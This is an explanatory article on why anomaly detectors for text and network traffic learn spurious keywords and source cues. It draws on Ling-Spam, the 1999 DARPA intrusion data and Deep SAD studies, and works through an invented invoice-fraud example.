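# Spurious cues in anomaly training data: why text classifiers learn keywords and sources instead of general signs of abnormality

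## What a spurious cue is, with a worked example

Text anomaly detection is the automatic search for rare, unwanted texts, called anomalies, among many ordinary ones. An anomaly may be a phishing email, a false news story, a prompt written to subvert a chatbot or a deceptive answer from a language model. A detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It scores each text by how likely it is to be an anomaly, and texts that score above a chosen threshold go to quarantine or to a human reviewer.

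Most detectors of this kind learn from texts that people have labelled as normal or anomalous. A training procedure adjusts the detector until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The labels don't include the reasons for them. Normal texts are plentiful and anomalies are scarce. In *TAD-Bench*, a benchmark for text anomaly detection, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) use 3,432 normal emails and 146 spam messages, having deliberately removed some of the spam to imitate its rarity in real mail. Labelled anomalies also go out of date. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2025) notes that new types keep appearing, and nobody can gather a representative sample of them beforehand. An unseen anomaly type is one with no examples in the training data, and catching some of these is a large part of what a detector is for.

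A hundred labelled anomalies usually have more in common than being anomalous. They may come from one criminal campaign that repeats a particular word, or from one website with its own formatting. A detector that learns to flag that word will match the labels very well but may be useless against the next campaign.

We can measure how well a detector works by its recall, the share of anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of normal texts it wrongly flags. Accuracy is a poor guide when anomalies are rare. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, imagine a million tweets, of which 100 mention a certain pie company. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but has a recall of zero.

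Both rates change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AUROC that Cao and colleagues report is 0.96 for email spam and only 0.56 for one collection of offensive posts. One weakness, which *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out, is that AUROC does not reflect the absolute number of errors. Even a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms over a million normal emails.

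### Cues, signs and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a feature that is associated with the anomaly label in the training data but not in other settings. A general sign is a feature that marks anomalies across settings and types of anomaly, such as a request that contradicts the sender's real identity. "Setting" here covers both source and domain. A text's source is the dataset, mailbox, website, author or sender it came from. Its domain is its subject area or context, such as company email or film reviews.

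Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the contrast with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will tend to appear in positive reviews. But other reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

A spurious cue is also called a shortcut. The general term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped together failures that researchers had studied under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well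 on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes were moved, because it had learned position. It could do this because position, shape and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes in the training pictures.

Text contains three kinds of cues: words, format and style, and source or sender. The early spam filter described in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) used all three. Graham reported that the word "click" alone would catch 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. The format cue "ff0000", the code for bright red in HTML email, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. Because the filter processed the headers along with the message, it also gave weight to server names, mailer versions and the addresses of trusted senders.

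Modern language models pick up the same kinds of cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted cues in a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. They inserted the word "honestly" more often the stronger the emotion, from never in neutral texts to always in excited ones. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, which means they trained the existing model further on these labelled texts. BERT labelled 91% of test texts correctly when the pattern held and 20% when they reversed it. When they used formal or casual style as the cue instead of "honestly", reversing the pattern cut accuracy from 89% to 30%. The planted cues followed the labels more closely than most natural cues do, but the results show that style can mislead a model about as badly as a single word.

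A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It is a lighter alternative to fine-tuning and leaves the model unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares the two approaches on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" was associated with positive reviews and "movie" with negative ones. The fine-tuned model scored 95.7% on reviews with this pattern and 53.3% on a harder set without it. A linear classifier on the frozen model dropped less, from 89.5% to 77.3%.

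The best-known example of a source cue comes from medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Text datasets also contain clues to their source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, trained a linear classifier on internal features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right on 95.4% of held-out prompts, compared with 5.6% expected from guessing. A detector trained on the pooled datasets could therefore easily learn to use the source, although this result alone does not prove that any detector does.

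### The invoice example

In an invented example, a company has labelled 1,000 normal emails and 100 anomalies. All the anomalies come from one wave of payment fraud. The token "invoice" (a token is a word or other unit of text that a classifier counts) appears in 90 of the anomalies and 10 of the normal emails. The general sign of abnormality is a request for credentials that does not fit the sender, such as a supplier asking for a staff password. It appears in 80 of the anomalies. It also appears in 20 of the normal emails, perhaps because colleagues sometimes write from private addresses.

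Naive Bayes, a classic method for sorting text, turns these counts into a score. It compares how often each feature occurs in the two classes, and it is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another within each class. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the calculation generally runs on logarithms, so that a product of probabilities becomes a sum. With two classes, the sum is:

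log-odds of anomaly = log [P(anomaly) / P(normal)] + the sum, over all features, of log [P(feature | anomaly) / P(feature | normal)]

The first term is the prior log-odds, the log-odds that an email is an anomaly before its features are considered. With 100 anomalies and 1,000 normal emails, it is log(0.1), or −2.30 in natural logarithms. Each feature then adds its log-likelihood ratio. "Invoice" occurs in 90% of anomalies and 1% of normal emails, a ratio of 90, so its presence adds 4.50. Its absence adds −2.29, because 10% of anomalies and 99% of normal emails lack the word. The credential request occurs in 80% of anomalies and 2% of normal emails, a ratio of 40, so its presence adds 3.69 and its absence adds −1.59. The probability that the email is an anomaly is 1 / (1 + e^−L), where L is the sum of these terms.

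| The email contains | Sum | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" and the credential request | −2.30 + 4.50 + 3.69 | 5.9 | 99.7% |
| the credential request only | −2.30 − 2.29 + 3.69 | −0.9 | 29% |
| "invoice" only | −2.30 + 4.50 − 1.59 | 0.6 | 65% |
| neither | −2.30 − 2.29 − 1.59 | −6.2 | 0.2% |

Suppose the company quarantines every email that scores above 50%. The familiar fraud has both features, so it scores 99.7% and is quarantined. Then the criminals switch to fake notices about expiring passwords, which contain the improper credential request but don't mention an invoice. The detector counts the missing keyword as evidence that the notices are legitimate, so they score 29% and reach the staff. A detector that used only the credential request would have given them −2.30 + 3.69 = 1.39, or 80%, and caught them. The company also quarantines a harmless bill from a real supplier,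 because it scores 65%.

At this threshold the detector flags every email that contains "invoice" and no others. The general sign changes the scores but never a decision, so the detector works as a keyword filter. Some versions of naive Bayes ignore absent features. Such a version would catch the password scam, with a score of 80%, but it would also flag the harmless bill, with a score of 90%.

The arithmetic is correct. Within the training data, "invoice" is the stronger evidence, with a ratio of 90 against 40, so fitting the training data favours using it. More elaborate training methods can favour the cue for other reasons too.

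### What a random split hides

Developers usually test a detector with a random train-test split, in which they shuffle the labelled examples, train on one part and test on the rest. In the invented company, the test emails then come from the same wave of fraud and the same mailboxes as the training emails, so "invoice" works as well in the test as it did in training. The detector's expected recall is 90% and its expected false positive rate is 1%. Its AUROC is about 0.99 if the two features are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. A rule based on the credential request alone would have a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 2% and an AUROC of 0.89, so the random split makes the keyword detector look better. The test results include the detector's errors, but ten missed anomalies and ten false alarms in 1,100 emails look like ordinary noise.

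Cross-validation does not reliably reveal spurious cues, because it splits one pool of data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set, so the same cues can appear in both training and test data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports an example from chest X-rays. Its classifier received only properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not the X-ray images themselves. In five-fold cross-validation it predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, where 0.5 is chance). On the dataset's separate official test set it scored 0.496.

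A held-out-source test deals with the problem more directly by reserving every example from one source for testing. Suppose the invented company borrows emails from a second firm, where the 100 anomalies are all password scams without the word "invoice" and the 1,000 normal emails come from an accounts department that uses the word in half of its mail. As before, 80 anomalies and 20 normal emails contain the credential request. The detector's recall is now zero and its false positive rate is 50%. Its AUROC, on the same assumption of independence, is about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The rule based on the credential request scores the same as it did at the first company.

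Such a test can only expose a cue that the new source lacks. If the second firm had suffered the same invoice fraud and received few real invoices, the detector would have passed. Real datasets can have this problem too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) took datasets that researchers use to test question-answering models on unfamiliar material, and trained new models on them. Even the less affected of these models relied significantly on three or four of the seven shortcuts it examined. When a test set shares a shortcut with the training set, relying on that shortcut can even raise the score. The choice of source therefore matters, and a test on one held-out source is weak evidence. Statistical tests that look for cues inside a dataset can supplement it.

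### Spurious for whom

Whether a cue is spurious depends on where the detector will be used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that holds during development but not during deployment. If the only fraud the invented company faced was invoice fraud, and it rarely received real invoices, its keyword would be a good feature.

Researchers often leave this condition unstated. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. Only 4% used a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 44%, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, but the papers rarely specified which new data. Bell and Wang point out that no feature can generalise to every possible setting, so requiring this would make all correlations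 spurious.

A cue can mislead even when it is relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no bearing on the label from features on which the label partly depends, and argues that partial dependence is more common in language tasks. "Invoice" is a feature of the second kind, because a criminal who wants a company to pay a false bill more or less has to mention a bill. Deleting the word from the training data would therefore remove real evidence about one type of fraud. Counts alone cannot determine which features to trust, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

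How useful a sender's address is as evidence depends on the mailbox. If a mailbox has exchanged hundreds of messages with one supplier, that supplier's address is strong evidence that a new message is harmless, unless somebody has broken into the supplier's account. In a stranger's mailbox, the same address is not useful evidence. Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter for this reason. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in much of his legitimate mail and in none of the spam, so it was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Personal filters could also fail. One spam message got through Graham's because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the surname of a friend. Graham noted that those words would have been neutral for the average user.

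## Spam filters and intrusion detectors, 1998 to 2010

Graham could train a filter on his own mail because nobody else had to read it. Researchers comparing filters needed a shared collection, but publishing an inbox exposes the people who wrote to it. The first public benchmarks for learned detectors were therefore substitutes for real data, and the way researchers assembled them introduced cues that had little to do with spam or attacks.

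### Ling-Spam

Until the late 1990s, most spam filters blocked messages that matched hand-written patterns, such as "be over 21". In 1998 Sahami and colleagues instead trained a naive Bayes classifier on labelled messages. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) reports that their results already varied with the origin of the mail. On a collection of spam and legitimate messages that users had chosen to save, the best version had a recall of 98.3% and a precision of 100% (precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam). On all the mail one user received in a year, recall was 80.0% and precision 92.3%. The second collection also contained much less spam, about 20% compared with 88%, which by itself lowers precision.

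Ling-Spam, also from 2000, was a collection that other researchers could download. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* describes how Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues combined 2,412 messages from the public archives of the Linguist list, a mailing list about linguistics, with 481 spam messages that the first author had received. The list's moderator kept spam out, so the researchers could safely label its messages as normal. They also removed text that the list's server had added, because a classifier could have used it to identify the normal messages.

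The label still matched the source exactly. Every normal message came from the linguistics mailing list and every spam message from one person's inbox, so a filter could do well by recognising messages about linguistics.

The method made no distinction between the two skills. Each feature recorded whether a particular word was present, and the researchers kept between 50 and 700 words with the highest mutual information with the label:

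MI(X; C) = the sum, over x and c, of P(x, c) · log [P(x, c) / (P(x) · P(c))]

Here x is "present" or "absent" and c is "spam" or "legitimate". The value is zero for a word equally common in both classes and higher for words that better separate them. A word typical of linguists can rank as high as a word typical of spammers. Naive Bayes then combined the selected words as in the invoice example.

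With a threshold of 50% and a somewhat simplified vocabulary, the filter had a recall of 82.8% and a precision of 99.5%, or about two false alarms in 2,412 normal messages. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, reports that the hand-written patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000 had a recall of 53% and a precision of 88% on the same collection. But the researchers found that the naive Bayes filter was not safe enough to delete mail unsupervised if losing a legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through.

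They also acknowledged that the Linguist messages were "more topic-specific than most users' incoming e-mail", though the list also carried job postings, software announcements and the occasional angry reply. They claimed only "useful preliminary conclusions" until better public collections existed. Their ten-fold cross-validation could not show how much the topic mattered, because the normal mail for both training and testing came from the same list.

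The filter could flag normal mail because it isn't about linguistics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "syntax" appears in half of the list's messages and in one of the 481 spam messages. Nearly all spam lacks the word, but only half of the normal mail does, so its absence roughly doubles the odds of spam, adding 0.69 to the log-odds. The prior log-odds are log(481/2,412) = −1.61. If a friend's lunch invitation lacks three such words and all the other features cancel out, its log-odds are −1.61 + 3 × 0.69 = 0.46, a score of 61%, and the filter flags it. With six such words missing, the score is 93%.

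None of these papers ran a filter trained on Ling-Spam on somebody's ordinary inbox, so how often this would have happened is unknown. PU1, a second collection from the same group, provides some indirect evidence. It also has 481 spam messages, but its 618 normal messages are the first author's personal mail, with every word replaced by a number for privacy. With the same settings as before, a filter trained and tested on PU1 had a recall of 79.6% and a precision of 98.0%. Recall barely changed, but the filter wrongly flagged about eight of the 618 normal messages, or 1.3%, compared with under 0.1% on Ling-Spam. With other ways of preparing the words, the false-alarm rate on PU1 was roughly four to seven times the rate on Ling-Spam, instead of fifteen. Topic may not be the only reason for the gap, since spam made up 44% of PU1 and 17% of Ling-Spam, and a higher share of spam in training raises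 every message's spam score. Schneider, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering*, tried several versions of naive Bayes on both collections and also found PU1 harder, with a best accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 98.9% on Ling-Spam.

For some users, such as linguists, linguistic vocabulary would be good evidence of legitimate mail, just as "Lisp" was in Graham's inbox. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suggested reading their experiment as a study of filters for open mailing lists, where a message about syntax probably belongs and an advert for cheap loans does not. Cormack's *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user can report the filter's mistakes, so a personal filter can keep learning what its user's mail looks like.

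Words are only a stand-in for what makes a message spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noted that any legitimate message becomes spam if somebody mails it blindly to thousands of people. The definition that Cormack quotes from a series of public filter evaluations refers to a sender with "no current relationship with the recipient". The lack of a relationship is closer to a general sign of spam than any word is, but Ling-Spam has no record of it because the dataset contains only the subject line and body of each message. PU1 made some use of it. Its compilers assumed that users would put regular correspondents in their address books and let their mail through unfiltered, so they kept only the first five messages from each sender.

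Later collections were closer to real inboxes. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* introduced six datasets that combine the normal mail of individual employees at Enron, an American energy company, with fresh spam, and preserve the order of the messages. The normal mail and the spam still came from different sources. Phishing researchers were still reusing both Ling-Spam and Enron mail two decades later.

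### The 1999 DARPA intrusion data

Researchers on network intrusion had the same privacy problem, since a full recording of real traffic contains private email and passwords. DARPA, the US military's research agency, therefore sponsored a simulated benchmark, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built. The benchmark consists of network data, not prose. Unlike spam filters, the detectors discussed here trained on attack-free traffic and flagged whatever departed from it, so they had no labelled attacks from which to learn a cue. But they could still be misled if the simulated attacks differed from the simulated normal traffic in some way unrelated to attacking.

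The laboratory built the simulation with great care. It used software to imitate users and based the mix of traffic on measurements from a real Air Force base. It generated emails from statistics on English word pairs and drew on public websites and mailing lists. It attacked four victim machines, mostly with published exploit code. In the 1999 edition, weeks 1 and 3 contained no attacks and were used for training. The test, in weeks 4 and 5, had 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new. Eight organisations entered 18 systems, and the top four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with at most ten false alarms a day.

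Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, examined why their own detectors did so well on this benchmark. One cue was the time-to-live value, a counter in every packet that routers reduce at each step so that lost packets eventually expire. In many attacks it was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan attributed this difference to the laboratory's use of different physical machines to generate attacks and background, even when both carried the same network address. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which never appeared in the training traffic.

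They then compared the attack-free weeks with traffic from a server at their own university, and found the simulation far too regular:

| Property of incoming traffic | Different values, simulated | Different values, real |
|---|---|---|
| Remote addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| First four bytes of connection options | 1 | 103 |
| Connection window size | 7 | 523 |
| Programs requesting web pages | 5 | 807 |

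The real sample was larger and a few years newer, which accounts for some of the difference. But the simulated counts levelled off early, while the real ones kept growing. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. On the real server, 45% of the addresses appeared in only one session, so new addresses were common. In the simulation, a new address usually meant an attack, even on public web and mail servers, which ought to receive connections from new addresses all the time.

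To show how much this mattered, Mahoney and Chan built a detector "that could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection, noted which values occurred in training, and raised an alarm at any other value. They used the first two weeks to find promising bytes and then ran the test. The version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the best systems of 1999.

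### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan wanted to repair the benchmark because it had been expensive to make and its attacks were mostly realistic. They shifted the timestamps on their university traffic so that it appeared to arrive during the simulation, with one hour of real traffic for each simulated hour. They left the labelled attacks unchanged.

If a property takes r<sub>S</sub> different values in the simulation and r<sub>R</sub> in real traffic, a mixture of the two has at least as many as the larger number and at most r<sub>S</sub> + r<sub>R</sub>. Adding 24,924 real addresses to 29 simulated ones therefore gives a mixture about as varied as the real traffic. Four of the five detectors in the study gave a never-seen value a score of tn/r, where t is the time since the last such value, n the number of training examples and r the number of different values seen in training. Raising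 r from 29 to about 24,900 divides the score by more than 800, other things being equal. Frequent new addresses lower it further by keeping t small. On mixed traffic, the detector that read the third address byte detected no attacks.

Mixing real and simulated traffic only works if the detector can't tell them apart. All the real traffic went to one server, so a detector that used the destination address could have learned one standard for that server and kept the old, artificially strict one for the simulated machines. Mahoney and Chan had to disguise the server's address for one detector and change the rules of others. Mixing could not fix some properties, including the destination address, because the real traffic supplied only one new value.

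They judged each detection by whether the property that triggered it had a sensible connection with the attack. A new sender address was a plausible reason to flag a password-guessing attack on a private login service, but not an attack on a public website. They acknowledged that the guidelines were somewhat subjective. The table gives the results at 100 false alarms, or 200 for SPADE, the only one of the five detectors they had not developed.

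| Detector | Caught, simulated traffic | Plausible | Caught, mixed traffic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Across the five detectors, total implausible detections fell from 160 to 25 when real traffic was mixed in. Plausible detections also fell, from 159 to 82, so mixing did more than remove the artefacts. Real traffic contains many harmless oddities, and to stay within a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector has to ignore more of them, along with some real attacks.

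The correction to the researchers' own published results was large. In *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes* (Mahoney, 2002), NETAD detected 132 of 185 attacks. A year later, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies*, a doctoral thesis at the Florida Institute of Technology, Mahoney (2003) reported that the best system detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users at ten false alarms a day, but called the figure misleading. A realistic expectation for the university's network was 30%, or 47% at 50 false alarms a day.

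These estimates rest on traffic from one server, which contained some unlabelled attacks of its own. If the training portion included such attacks, they could have hidden similar ones in the test and made the detectors look worse than they were. The detectors were still of some use on real networks. *Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) reports that LERAD detected most of the attacks that had got past the firewall of a university department's server.

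Few network operators adopted learned anomaly detectors, however, despite years of research. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that this was because finding attacks is fundamentally harder for machine learning than the tasks at which it had succeeded. Learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new. Errors in intrusion detection have serious consequences, suitable training data is scarce, and normal traffic varies enormously. An operator also needs to know what an alarm means, since unusual traffic is not necessarily hostile. Sommer and Paxson recommended aiming a detector at a narrow, well-understood threat and examining why it detects what it does, instead of relying on its detection rate.

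## Whether known anomalies help to find unknown ones, 2013 to 2026

Sommer and Paxson argued that learning algorithms recognise the familiar better than they find the new, so a developer with a few labelled anomalies has to decide whether to train on them. The developer can train a classifier to separate them from normal examples, as the spam filters of 2000 did, or model normal data alone and flag whatever departs from it, as the DARPA detectors did. The classifier learns about known anomalies, including any cue they happen to share. The model of normal data avoids that risk, but it also flags harmless oddities and makes no use of what the developer already knows about anomalies.

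### The case against plain classification

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2013) argued in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* that anomaly detection should not start from a classifier. Ordinary classification assumes that similar examples share a label and that the test data resemble the training data. But anomalies need not resemble one another, and new kinds keep appearing. A new attack can easily fall on the normal side of the classifier's boundary because the training data contained no anomalies in that region.

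They illustrated the problem with artificial points in two dimensions. The training data had two clusters of normal points and one cluster of anomalies, and two more anomaly clusters appeared only in the test data. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, did worse than a model of normal data alone, no matter how many labels it had. When the training data included all three anomaly clusters, the classifier did much better than that model.

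The model of normal data was support vector data description (SVDD), which encloses the bulk of the training data in a sphere. Its score is:

f(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²

Here φ(x) is the list of features that represents example x, c is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius. A positive score means the example lies outside the sphere and counts as an anomaly. Görnitz and colleagues' method, SSAD, keeps the sphere but uses labels to adjust it, penalising known normal examples that lie outside and known anomalies that lie inside. An unfamiliar example far from the centre still counts as an anomaly.

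The researchers tested SSAD on web traffic from a research institute, mixed with 27 classes of attack. The features recorded which three-byte strings each connection contained, much as the early spam filters recorded words. No attack class appeared in both the training and test data. SSAD and the normal-only SVDD caught the unmodified attacks equally well, so the labels made no difference. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. The normal-only detector's score, an AUROC restricted to false positive rates of at most 1%, fell to 70%. SSAD separated the disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly once 15% of the training examples had labels. Labeling 3% was enough when the method chose which uncertain or unfamiliar examples a person should label.

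This is evidence that labels for some attacks can help to catch others, but the researchers generated all the attacks with one toolkit, recorded them against one decoy server and disguised them in the same way. SSAD could have learned traces of that process, and holding out attack classes would not have exposed this. The test on real traffic also compared SSAD only with other sphere methods, so the claim that classifiers miss new classes rested on the artificial points.

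### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

SSAD needs features chosen in advance, whereas Deep SVDD, from 2018, learns its own from unlabelled data assumed to be mostly normal. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Training begins with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the original from that list. The compressing half becomes the detector. The developer runs the training data through it once and fixes the average output as the centre, c. Further training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared distance between its outputs and c, with a small penalty on large weights. The network therefore has to keep what normal examples have in common and discard what varies among them. The anomaly score of a new example is the distance of its output from c.

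Deep SAD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced, adds labelled examples to the same procedure. If d is an example's distance from c, training minimises:

loss = [sum of d² over unlabelled examples + η × (sum of d² over known normal examples + sum of 1/d² over known anomalies)] / (n + m) + weight penalty

There are n unlabelled and m labelled examples, and η sets how much the labels count. A known anomaly at distance 0.5 from the centre c adds 4 to the sum over labelled examples, but at distance 2 it adds only 0.25, so training pushes it away from c. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance for anomalies, but the loss could then fall without limit and training broke down. Anomalies may lie in any direction from c as long as they are far from it, so Deep SAD doesn't require them to gather in one place.

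With no labelled examples, the formula reduces to Deep SVDD's. After training, the two methods use the same scoring rule, as *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) points out. If a developer trains both on the same normal data with the same network, any systematic difference in their results comes from the labels.

Neither formula specifies which features the network should use. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) gives an example from a related image detector. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a well-known collection have a watermark in the lower left corner. The detector gave the watermark high scores and the horses lower ones, because the watermark separated the training pictures well.

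Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three collections of small images, each with ten classes. They treated one class as normal, took labelled anomalies from one other class, and included all nine anomaly classes in the test, so eight were new. An ordinary classifier detected the new classes poorly when it had few labels. Deep SAD detected them better, and the labels still improved its results, most clearly on the most complex images. In a further experiment, detection improved as the labelled anomalies came from more classes, and the classifier eventually matched Deep SAD on two of the three collections.

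Outlier exposure extends this idea by training the detector on a large and varied set of auxiliary anomalies, which need not resemble the ones it will face. The more varied they are, the less likely it is that one keyword separates them all from normal data. But if they all come from different sources than the normal data, the detector can still learn to separate them by source.

### When labels make a detector worse

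Ruff and colleagues concluded that methods like theirs "should always be preferred" when some labels are available. But they averaged their scores over nine anomaly classes, which can hide losses on individual classes. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measured each class separately in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* and found such losses.

Relative scoring bias is the difference in recall between two detectors with the same false positive rate. Here, one detector is trained with some labelled anomalies and the other on normal data alone. A positive value means that the labels improved recall for the anomalies in question, and a negative value means that they reduced it.

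If the scores of normal examples and of anomalies both follow bell curves, each detector's recall has a simple formula:

recall = 1 − Φ[(σ<sub>n</sub>z + μ<sub>n</sub> − μ<sub>a</sub>) / σ<sub>a</sub>]

The normal scores have mean μ<sub>n</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>n</sub>, and the anomaly scores have mean μ<sub>a</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>a</sub>. Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and z is the point where the share above it equals the chosen false positive rate. The relative scoring bias is the second detector's recall minus the first's.

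If normal scores have a mean of 0, and normal and anomaly scores both have a standard deviation of 1, a false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold at z = 1.645. For an unseen type of anomaly with a mean score of 2 under the normal-only detector, recall is 1 − Φ(−0.355), or about 64%. If training with labelled anomalies lowers that mean to 1, recall falls to 1 − Φ(0.645), or about 26%, so the relative scoring bias is −38 percentage points.

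Recall can fall even if the scores of unseen anomalies don't change. If training raises the standard deviation of scores for normal examples from 1 to 1.5, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.47 to keep false alarms at 5%. Recall on the unseen type drops from 64% to 32%.

A test that pools known and unseen types of anomaly can easily hide a drop in recall on the unseen type. Suppose the labels also raise the mean score of the known type from 1 to 4, which lifts its recall from 26% to 99%. If the known type makes up 80% of the test anomalies, overall recall rises from 34% to 84% even though recall on the unseen type falls from 64% to 26%.

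Ye and colleagues looked for such effects in images of clothing, satellite data and records of radio-spectrum misuse, none of which is text. They compared two detectors trained only on normal data with four counterparts that also learned from labelled anomalies, and found similar trends in all of them. The table shows their results for Deep SVDD and Deep SAD, with "similar" and "dissimilar" referring to the measured distance between examples.

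| Normal data | Labelled anomalies | Effect of the labels on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tops | Shirts, similar to tops | Rose on types similar to shirts, such as pullovers; unchanged or much lower on dissimilar types |
| Tops | Sneakers, dissimilar to tops | Rose to 80% or more on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags; fairly stable on other types |
| Tops | Shirts and sneakers, in three different proportions | Rose on most types; fell on trousers in all three cases |
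| Normal radio use | One type of misuse, similar to normal use | Rose from almost 0 to above 93% on that type and a similar one; fell by over 50% on two dissimilar types |
| Normal radio use | A type of misuse dissimilar to normal use | Changed little |

Labels did the most harm when the known anomalies resembled normal data. Ye and colleagues suggest that such anomalies force a larger change in the scoring function than anomalies that already stand out, because the detector has to separate things it previously scored alike. If the same holds for text, phishing is a difficult case, since a good phishing email imitates ordinary mail. A detector trained on fake invoices might have to rely so heavily on invoice details that it becomes worse at spotting fake password notices.

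These experiments do not identify the features behind the losses. A detector that has learned what shirts look like may be relying on their shape, which is real evidence of a shirt and not a spurious cue. Labeled examples can therefore make a detector too specific even when they contain no accidental keyword or source, so removing such cues from the training data would not fully solve the problem.

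Developers also can't easily measure the bias before deployment. Ye and colleagues proved a bound on how many test examples are enough to estimate it to a given accuracy. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples, and cutting the share of anomalies from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound's leading term by roughly a hundred. The bound also assumes that the test anomalies are a representative sample of those that will occur in deployment, and developers don't have such a sample when the types are unknown.

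### Cues in detectors trained only on normal data

A developer could avoid these losses by discarding the labels, but a detector trained only on normal data can also give correct results by relying on spurious cues. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined three kinds of image detector trained this way. For each picture, they calculated which pixels had contributed most to the anomaly score and compared these with the pixels that were abnormal. They subtracted this agreement from the detector's AUROC. A large gap meant that the detector performed well but based its scores largely on the wrong pixels.

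The gap was largest for a deep detector of defective toothbrushes, whose AUROC was 96.4 while the agreement was only about 20, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Another detector identified contaminated bottles with an AUROC of 95.0, but it relied on fine details at the edge of the bottle rather than the large contamination in the middle. A third reacted mainly to the grain of a piece of wood and much less to its holes.

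Kauffmann and colleagues attributed these errors more to the structure of the detectors than to coincidences in the data. The wood detector, for instance, in effect measured how far each picture was from the average training picture, so unusual grain outweighed a few small holes. More data would not have fixed this, but combining several kinds of detector helped. The findings depend on the method used to trace scores back to pixels, and the agreement measure may give a low score to a detector that uses only part of a real defect.

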